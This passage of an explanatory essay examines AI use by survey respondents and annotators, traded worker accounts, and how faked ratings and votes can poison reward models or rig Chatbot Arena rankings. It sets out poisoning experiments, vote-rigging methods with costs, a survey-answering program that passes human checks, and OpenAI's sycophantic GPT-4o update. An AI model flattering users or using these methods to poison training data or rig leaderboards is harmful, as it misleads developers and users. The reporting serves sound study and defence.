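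The classifier used only the text, so the researchers could check its labels against whether the workers had copied and pasted. It labelled 55% of the summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied and pasted, and 9% when the worker hadn't. This makes the estimate fairly credible for summaries. But the researchers had chosen the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so the estimate may be too high for other tasks.

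They then tried to prevent AI use. They randomly split 720 people into nine groups, combining three versions of the instructions with three levels of difficulty. For the indirect request, they asked people to use their own words, and for the direct one, they told them not to use a model. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
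|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. A direct request on its own lowered estimated use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but the share of people who admitted using a model fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The groups had only about 80 people each, so these differences are rough, but the request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use. Of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast finish, only 11 admitted it.

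### What copying and pasting reveals

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied an ordinary survey instead of a task chosen to suit a model. In July and August 2025 they asked 250 Americans how they felt about drones collecting data about them. They paid $1.25 for the five-minute version and $2.50 for the ten-minute version. Previous buyers on the participants' platform had approved more than 98% of each participant's work.

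The survey page recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, and anything participants copied or pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
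|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, with pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by hand |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the differences within Prolific could be, since 8% of 50 is only four people. The true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and the request not to use AI may have had no effect. The table also does not show that Prolific improved after 2023, because Veselovsky and colleagues used a different task and method of detecting AI.

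The rules need to be strict because honest people copy and paste too. Excluding the group that couldn't paste, nearly 31% of participants did so at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Counting all of them as AI users would probably overstate AI use several times over.

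Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a model. They tried to collect confirmed examples in a pilot by telling 88 students either to use a model or not to, but the students behaved differently from paid online workers. The rules for detecting model use could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in another program, and they could miss model-written text entered some other way. Two researchers also judged the answers by reading them, and their judgments differed from the rules' results for 17 participants.

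Other evidence supports the rules, though. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose scientists, most often Alan Turing and Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle".

The 41 participants behind the 83.7% figure may not be 41 separate people. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few people may have been running many accounts. The platform's data would be no better in that case, but the figure would be weak evidence of ordinary workers' habits.

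### What happened when pasting was blocked

Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for a second group on Mechanical Turk. Fewer answers seemed to come from a model, although they couldn't compare the rates directly because they relied mainly on pasting to detect model use. But 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, or "traffic jam" to a question about combining data. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

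These participants didn't want to write about drones, and blocking paste to keep them from using a chatbot didn't change that. It also removed the best evidence of who was using AI, so Xu and Malkin recommend letting people paste and recording it. They suspect that a block would work better on other platforms, but it is also less necessary where most people answer in good faith.

The multiple-choice answers also support this. Only 67% of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Many flagged participants probably had a chatbot write their paragraphs and then clicked through the rest without reading. Someone who submits a polished paragraph may therefore have answered the multiple-choice questions carelessly. This matters for AI developers because choosing the better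 of two answers also takes only a click.

Flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the later version of the Veselovsky study, people who admitted using a model spent 22% less time on the task, a much smaller saving than a chatbot's speed would suggest. People who use models may be saving effort more than time, or working on several tasks at once.

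### Why sameness matters more than polish

AI-assisted answers often look better than human ones to a buyer who grades each answer separately. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as machine-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged answers had a median of 31 words and mentioned four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others.

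When the buyer puts the answers together, the flagged ones add less variety. Xu and Malkin used software to measure how similar in meaning the answers in each group were. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity was 0.535 among flagged answers and 0.347 among the rest. The flagged answers each covered more themes, but these were mostly the same themes, covered in similar ways.

Researchers buy many answers because people's differences and mistakes partly cancel out. This works less well if the answers share a source. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative about the average:

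effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, 200 answers count as 200, but if ρ is 0.05, they count as about 18, and adding more answers can't raise that figure above 20. The similarity scores can't be used directly as ρ, because even independent answers to the same question share some words and ideas. Still, the formula shows that a slight tendency to agree can waste most of a survey's budget.

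When AI-written answers are similar to each other, they can also pull a survey's result towards the model's opinions, which better grammar alone would not do. About 30% of unflagged participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of flagged ones. If a model wrote 40% of the answers in a survey and they followed this pattern, the researcher would find that about 22% of people wanted deletion.

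Shared chatbot answers also undermine a common check on annotation quality, which is how often annotators agree. Suppose three annotators independently choose between two answers, and each is right 75% of the time. All three agree on only 44% of questions, but the majority is right on 84%. If all three instead copy the same answer from a chatbot that is also right 75% of the time, they always agree, but the majority is right on only 75%. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of care would rate the chatbot labels higher, even though they are less accurate than the independent majority.

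Neither study's similarity figures are conclusive on their own. In Xu and Malkin's data, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others from Prolific, so comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the platforms. A few people with many accounts would also produce similar answers. Veselovsky and colleagues avoided the platform problem by using only Prolific, where machine-written summaries scored 46% for homogeneity and the others 27%. But their classifier selected texts that resembled a model's writing, and such texts tend to resemble each other. The result is probably right, because both studies found it despite having different weaknesses.

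### Surveys answered without a person

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that used a language model to complete surveys without a human, giving coherent, plausible answers. It passed the usual quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025). The checks included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions meant to expose a machine, such as ones that a machine can answer but most people can't. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

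Such a respondent can be cheap to run. If reading and answering a survey took 5,000 tokens, the most expensive model in Musser's 2023 comparison would have cost 30 cents per survey, and the older one 1 cent. Xu and Malkin paid respondents $1.25 for a survey, so either model would have left a profit.

Showing that something is possible and profitable doesn't establish how often it happens. Xu and Malkin found no sign of autonomous agents in their 2025 data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) described a study in April that found they weren't yet common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued in a reply to Westwood that he had overstated the danger and treated several distinct risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

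Prolific has an interest in this dispute because it sells access to human respondents. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the study in Retraction Watch's report, and one co-wrote the reply. Xu and Malkin, who are university researchers, reached a similar conclusion, but they examined only 250 people and did so before browser agents were widely available.

Three commercial agents that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026 were less deceptive than Westwood's program. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of 90, but none of the 30 that asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 28. Claude and Perplexity identified themselves as AI in nearly every survey they finished, although each occasionally misidentified itself as another company's product. A simple question about AI use would therefore catch many people who send an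 ordinary agent, but not someone who builds a program that denies being AI.

Much of what looks like automation may be the work of people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English. A chatbot would be especially useful to them because it corrects the clumsy English that used to give them away.

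### What researchers notice

Researchers who collect written answers know that some respondents use AI, but they disagree on how to handle it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. A researcher who saw a single case would count, so this doesn't mean that AI wrote 44% of the answers. People who had seen the problem may also have been more likely to take the survey.

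The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. They had run more studies where they could have seen it, but they may also be better at spotting it, which would mean newer researchers are missing cases.

Most of the 44 relied on style or unusually fast completion to detect AI use, and only five used automated detectors. Speed can identify careless work, but Xu and Malkin's slow participants suggest that it is a poor test for AI. Researchers who check only for speed can't tell how many slow workers used a chatbot.

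Of the 44 who found suspected AI answers, 57% excluded at least some of them, while 14% kept some without any special treatment. Readers of the resulting studies may be unable to tell which policy applied. Nine of the 155 respondents also said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, although nobody had asked them not to.

The share of respondents who admit to using AI varies a lot with the question. Nobody on Prolific told Xu and Malkin that they had used AI, not even those who had been pasting answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used a model for open-ended questions. People probably find a question about their general habits less threatening than one about the survey they are being paid to complete.

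### People who train AI with AI

More than a third of the experienced researchers Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed had collected answers to train machine-learning models. AI developers buy much more of this data, and some of the people they pay describe the same shortcuts.

In 2023 Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. At the time of the interview, the annotator was using it to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He said he got high marks for quality, as one would expect if reviewers judge each answer separately.

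Matthew Sparkes's New Scientist report, *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it*, drew on several whistleblowers and found that people who were supposed to supply high-quality conversations and tests had chatbots produce them. The report described the practice as seemingly widespread. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You*, a June 2026 blog post, quotes the finding.

Infrapink, a forum user, posted passages that appear to come from the same report. One worker, "Alice", says she feels no guilt and that only the sloppiest people get caught. Another, "Bob", says he broke the rules on AI while working for Outlier and was then promoted to a role that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops. He also says managers wavered between mild tolerance and a complete ban. People who break a rule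 have a reason to believe that everyone else does too, so these accounts may overstate how common the practice is.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) provides better evidence because it draws on internal documents as well as interviews. In September, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said employers had dismissed contractors for using AI, and one of the three shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, said it prohibits AI use and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

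According to one document, contractors who review others' work should not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern, including repetitive wording and very fast work, and shouldn't tell people why they are under suspicion. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but also for honest contractors to defend themselves. If few contractors use AI, honest ones could make up a large share of the suspects, as genuine comments do among those a detector flags.

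The reviewers themselves are not allowed to use AI translation or the writing assistant Grammarly. This rule bans the Polish engineer's corrected English as well as a chatbot verdict submitted unread. It is easier to enforce than a rule requiring reviewers to form their own opinions, but it may exclude people whose judgement the developer wants.

A ban on AI also doesn't prevent other careless work. Another contractor, who has trained models for various companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These choices include no text to examine, and a reward model learns from them as it does from any other choice.

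### Accounts for sale

The person doing the work may not be the one the company approved. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade on Facebook and WhatsApp in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and other companies. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so an account from Europe or North America is worth far more than one from India or Kenya. Some workers in poorer countries buy these accounts, while others do the tasks for an account's owner, who keeps part of the pay.

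AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover in the market for accounts. One seller offered a European account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After a reporter had paid him $100 in all, he demanded $50 more and never delivered the account. Another seller offered access to an Indian account for $25. When the reporters advertised for a worker to use an account for 40% of the earnings, a Kenyan man replied that he already got 50% from the Canadian owner of another account. A man who said he managed a team of such workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

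If a working account costs $70, a buyer who gets banned loses only two hours' pay at $35 an hour. But the one seller the reporters paid was running a scam, so the real price could be much higher. The reporters showed that people try to trade accounts, but they did not establish how many of Outlier's accounts have changed hands. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

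Work from a traded account isn't necessarily written by AI. A Kenyan who uses a Canadian's account may be good at mathematics and answer every question himself. The developer would still be wrong to treat his answers as Canadian opinions, and it would know nothing about his qualifications because it checked only the owner's. If he uses a chatbot, the owner takes much of the blame when the company finds out.

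### Do experts behave like survey respondents?

Leading AI developers increasingly pay professionals to define good work in fields where a computer can't check the answer. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows "Katya", a former content marketer who joined Mercor. The advert that first led her there promised at least $45 an hour. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

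AI use is probably less common at Mercor than on Mechanical Turk. Katya had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Someone paid by the hour also gains less from finishing quickly than someone paid by the task. The 83.7% in Xu and Malkin's study, whose data included clusters of related internet addresses, is therefore a poor guide to Mercor's workforce.

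Mercor's contractors may still use AI more often than the lower figures from Prolific suggest. Writing an ideal answer is more like writing the summaries, about a third of which came from a model in 2023, than answering a short survey about drones. The contractors also have less to lose than their pay suggests, because the work may not last. Katya's project stopped after two days and never resumed. A contractor who expects another 200 hours at $45 an hour risks losing $9,000 by using a chatbot, while one who expects only two more eight-hour days risks $720.

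The contractors' testimony doesn't establish the rate of AI use either. One told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1% or 20%. The testimony does show that screening and monitoring haven't eliminated the practice on projects for a leading developer.

Experts can at least check what a chatbot writes. A lawyer who corrects a model's draft may produce a better answer than she would have written alone, and the developer benefits from her corrections. If she approves the draft without reading it, the developer has paid a professional's hourly rate for text it could have generated for a few cents.

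## How faked votes and ratings change a trained model

A developer can screen the annotators it pays and dismiss the ones who cheat. It also learns from people it hasn't screened, because anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answer or vote in a public comparison of two models. These people aren't paid by the task, so they have little reason to save time by having a chatbot rate or vote for them. But someone who wants to change what a model says or how high it ranks can submit dishonest ratings or votes.

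### Channels open to the public

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most direct way for fake ratings to reach a model. OpenAI uses users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers in training, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that people used the feedback features mainly to report poor performance and less often to report harmful or biased answers. If a typical user rates one answer in a hundred, someone who rates every answer counts as much as a hundred typical users.

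Forum votes can also affect training. Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, pairs Reddit replies to the same post and uses their upvotes to decide which one people preferred. The voters may not know that their votes can be used to train a model. The Zurich researchers' bots earned over 10,000 points of karma on r/changemyview, so a later dataset built the same way from that forum could label the bots' comments as preferred.

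People can also vote on models directly on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena's *FAQ* says the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can test several versions of an unreleased model under false names. Arena then gives them the results privately, along with conversation data for improving the model. Votes can therefore influence which version is released and what data the developer trains on.

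A high rank on Arena is valuable enough that developers tune models for it, which they can do without fake votes. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had entered was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some developers use engagement as the reward. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to reject a chatbot's weaker draft replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer, and the researchers estimated that this raised user retention by more than 30%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for a coding model, in which they release a version,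 observe how users respond and train the next version on those responses.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions as a reward. Across ten past updates, the reward model's predicted rate of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The model therefore predicted clicks very well, but that doesn't establish that the answers were better. According to the paper, using this reward alone would put too much weight on a positive tone.

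### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

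The users and their reactions in this episode were real, and someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may well have enjoyed it. Goodhart's law applied even though nobody was manipulating the ratings. The episode still shows that public ratings can help change a model that millions of people use.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change may have played a part and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, but it didn't say by how much. To measure that, it would have to compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, and it has published no such comparison.

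OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. But those tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. People who reward flattery during training will probably reward it during a test too. Someone faking ratings would probably also favor the same kind of response in both, if the fake ratings reached both the training data and the test.

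Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its metrics looked good, and later called that the wrong decision.

### How far fakes move a reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her business plan. Answer A points out a serious flaw and answer B praises the plan. If some of the recorded comparisons between A and B are fake, the developer observes

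observed preference for A = (1 − e)p + eq

Here e is the share of comparisons that are fake, p is the share of genuine raters who prefer A, and q is the share of fakes that choose A. If 60% of genuine raters prefer A and 10% of comparisons are fake, random fakes (q = 0.5) lower the observed preference to 59%. Coordinated fakes that always choose B (q = 0) lower it to 54%.

The drop from 60% to 54% looks small, but a reward model converts these percentages into scores. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is the difference between two answers' scores that would reproduce the observed preference:

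reward gap = r_A − r_B = ln(observed preference for A ÷ observed preference for B)

The genuine gap is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or 0.41. Random fakes reduce it to 0.36, a fall of about 10%, and coordinated fakes reduce it to 0.16, a fall of about 60%. If coordinated fakes make up one sixth of the comparisons, the observed preference is 50% and the gap disappears. If they make up more than one sixth, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher.

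| Genuine raters who prefer A | Genuine reward gap | Gap with 10% random fakes | Gap with 10% coordinated fakes | Share of coordinated fakes that erases the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.45 | 44% |

Faked votes most easily overturn a preference when real voters are closely divided, as they often are about tone or bluntness. It is much harder to overturn the nearly unanimous preference for a correct answer over a wrong one.

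Fake votes cast at random can shrink a measured preference but never reverse it, however many there are. They mostly waste money, because if 10% of votes are random fakes, the developer needs nearly a quarter more comparisons to be equally sure of the preference. More data doesn't help against coordinated fakes if it contains the same share of them.

Training can also magnify a difference in scores. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its starting version, and a lighter penalty lets small reward gaps change its answers more. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, ideal training on the genuine data would make it give answer A 98% of the time. Random fakes would lower that to 97%, and coordinated ones to 83%.

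The share e must be measured among comparisons that bear on the same question. A thousand fakes among a million genuine comparisons are only 0.1% of the data. But if all the fakes and only 5,000 of the genuine comparisons concern business plans, the fakes make up a sixth of the relevant data, enough to erase a 60% preference.

In practice, training a reward model on one subject affects how it scores others. Genuine comparisons of essays may teach it to score honest criticism of business plans highly, which would limit the damage from fakes. But fake comparisons of business plans could also distort how it scores essays. The formula doesn't show which effect will be larger.

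### Experiments with poisoned ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether an ordinary user's ratings could change what a model tells everyone. They trained small open models, with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. An existing public dataset stood in for ordinary users' ratings.

Researchers first tested an attacker who could write directly into the training data. After training, the model endorsed invented facts, such as the existence of a fictional animal, in 97% of two-option questions and 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only such scores wouldn't have noticed the attack.

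An ordinary user has less power because she can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. Hillel and colleagues therefore limited the second attacker to rating the model's own answers. After training, they asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's prompts.

| What the ratings promoted | Two-option questions, before | Two-option questions, after | Open questions, after |
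|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 5% | 65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

In the two-option tests, a model that picked at random would choose the poisoned answer half the time, so the 53% score for insecure code could mean that the model had no preference. The scores of 65% and 81% are clearer evidence that it had come to favour the false answers.

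The ratings hardly changed the model's factual claims on open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. When the researchers poisoned half of a set of 10,000 ratings, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can shift a model towards something it can already do more easily than they can teach it a new fact. Flattery would also be easier to promote, since every chatbot can produce it.

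For false financial news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed a hundred of them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still gave the false answer 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings did little to counter the fakes because they were mostly about other things, and Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation. So the result doesn't contradict the formula, even though only 1% of the data was fake. The experiment doesn't show that a hundred fakes would work on a subject that thousands of genuine users also rate.

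The training method mattered too. The main results come from a method that uses ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up. When the researchers switched to a common method that uses pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time in two-option questions and stated it in 5% of open-ended answers. The 11% is a far weaker effect than the 65% from the first method, though the researchers call the two methods' results comparable.

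A few users could plausibly change a small model's answers on a neglected subject if its developer trained on unfiltered ratings. The researchers didn't test this on a commercial chatbot. They told major developers about the problem, and those companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Arena's main protection is that voters don't know which models they are comparing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. A manipulator could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

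The researchers simulated the effect using about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 fake votes. Casting those votes required about 206,000 interactions with the site, because the manipulator has to enter questions and wait for the model to appear. Low-ranked models had fewer genuine votes and were easier to move. Lifting one from 129th place to 125th took 381 votes and 24,000 interactions.

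Without any defences, the main cost would be about $440 to build the software that recognises the model. Requiring people to log in would force the manipulator to buy accounts too, but these may not cost much. At 8.6 cents each, the price of a fake Facebook account in Riga, and with a limit of 100 interactions per account, the accounts needed for the 206,000 interactions would cost only about $180. A limit of ten would raise that to about $1,800 but would also restrict honest enthusiasts.

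Rejecting repeated questions would work much better in principle. Huang and colleagues estimated that a manipulator would then spend about $2.20 per action preparing for new questions, or roughly $450,000 in this example. A developer promoting its own model would spend far less, because it could hide a recognisable pattern in the model's answers or check them against its own records.

A given model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons on Chatbot Arena, so a manipulator who votes only when it appears wastes most interactions. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that votes on the other comparisons can also affect the model's rank, because a rival's score falls when it loses to a third model. In simulations, hundreds of such votes could improve a model's position, although the manipulator has to recognise every model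 instead of just one.

The most recent of these studies, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026), simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places, and a gain of two or three places required fewer than 2% of the votes. Another method was to enter copies of models that the promoted model beats more reliably than its rivals do, which raised it by up to 15 places.

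A third method works with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask questions in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer they prefer. In the simulation, this moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Checking for false votes wouldn't expose the method because the votes are honest, but the questions no longer represent what people ask. In the most extreme case, combining this method with copied models raised one model 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten.

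Unlike in the poisoning experiment, the number of fake votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes. On Arena, all the votes feed into one ranking, so genuine votes offset fake ones. In this dataset, 2,000 fake votes can raise a model two or three places. If the proportion holds, the same gain would take about 100,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate.

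A ranking's protection against fake votes depends on the gap between scores as well as the number of genuine votes, because models with nearly equal scores can change places after a tiny change in the data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. In this sensitivity test, the researchers could choose exactly which votes to remove. A manipulator can't delete other people's votes, but the result is a reason not to read much into a lead of one place.

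### How Arena's operators responded

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and then worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how often people could vote, and a filter for answers that reveal a model's name. It was adding logins and further tests to tell people from bots. The researchers concluded that these measures could make manipulation much more expensive but couldn't stop someone who hired many people to vote.

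In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. That is weak evidence that there were none, since successful manipulators would try to look like ordinary voters. All three manipulation studies avoided interfering with the live site, so they don't show how many fake votes would have got past its defences.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began correcting for biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, including a tendency to favour the model on the left. In June it launched a separate ranking for AI agents, based on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. Both changes make honest votes or actions more informative, but bots can also perform actions such as downloading a file. No entry in the log from late April to October 2026 records the removal of votes for fraud. Arena may have found no fraudulent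 votes, or it may filter them without announcing it.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a different ranking method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this method, the largest gain from entering copied models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Developers already train on AI feedback

Developers now have AI models compare many answers, and they reward solutions in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. If AI feedback is good enough to use on purpose, it might seem harmless to accidentally use some that was passed off as human ratings.

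The objection holds for tasks with reliable checks, such as arithmetic, where fake ratings can't make a wrong sum pass a calculator check. It also holds when the model and the person would have made the same choice, because q then equals p and the observed preference doesn't change. Human votes aren't always more robust than AI ones, either. The study of dropped votes found that rankings based on AI judges weren't systematically more or less sensitive to those drops than rankings based on crowds of people.

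But a check covers only what someone thought to test. The insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment did what the user had asked for, so it would pass a test of whether the program works. Only a separate security test would catch it.

A developer that deliberately uses AI feedback knows which model made each judgement and what instructions it had, so it can measure that model's biases and correct for them. If annotators secretly copy a chatbot's judgements, the developer doesn't know which ratings to correct or which chatbot they came from.

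The greater loss is that human ratings become a less independent check on AI. Suppose a developer uses an AI judge to rate most of its model's answers and buys 1,000 human comparisons to check the judge, which actually agrees with people 70% of the time. If annotators copied 300 of the comparisons from a chatbot that always agrees with the judge, the measured agreement rises to 79% and the number of disagreements falls from 300 to 210. The developer loses almost a third of the disagreements it paid people to find, which show where the judge is wrong.

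Ratings that annotators copy from chatbots can also change what a model learns, even if nobody means to manipulate it. Suppose 45% of people prefer the longer of two answers, but chatbots choose it 80% of the time. If a third of the ratings come from chatbots, 57% of all ratings will favour the longer answer. The reward model then learns to favour length, although most people prefer the shorter answer. Because chatbots tend to share the same biases, their ratings are more like coordinated fake ratings than random ones.

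The objection is therefore weakest for the judgements that developers still most need people to make, about tone, tact and whether an answer is good for the person who asked. In April 2025, OpenAI's automated evaluations and user ratings looked good, but a few testers who had spent time with the model thought something was wrong. If they had submitted a chatbot's opinion instead of their own, OpenAI might have had no early warning.

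## Ways to make faking costly again

Language models removed most of the cost of writing a fake comment, and no defence is likely to bring it back. Platforms and AI developers can still raise the cost of faking in other ways, by requiring an account with years of history or a scarce proof of identity. They can also reduce what fakers get for their money.

### Account history

Nobody can open an account today and make it five years old. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested how well a detector works using account features without text. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts labelled by hand, 43% of them as bots. One classifier used 24 account features, such as age, followers, posting rate and the form of the username. Another used 12 features of the text in the profile description and one post. A third used both sets.

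| Features used | AUC | People wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The account features alone did almost as well as the combined model, though the tiny gap was statistically significant in Katyal's test.

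Katyal then altered the bots' posts to look more like people's, for instance by removing extra links and hashtags. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts. When Katyal replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The account classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout. None of its features depend on what a post contains, so the changes could not affect it, and its high initial AUC is more informative than its stability.

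More than half of the 24 features describe things like the username and profile, most of which an operator can set for free. But removing either the username or the profile features hardly lowered the AUC. The most important features were rates that depend on the account's age, such as followers gained per day, and a new account can't easily imitate those.

The data date from 2017 and 2018, and the people in the sample weren't typical users. About 46% had a verified badge, and they typically had about 9,800 followers, compared with about 175 for the bots. So the classifier was partly separating well-known people from bots. A newcomer with 30 followers has more in common with the bots, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary users is probably higher than the 3.4% measured here. Even at 3.4%, if 5% of accounts were bots, only about 58% of flagged accounts would be bots.

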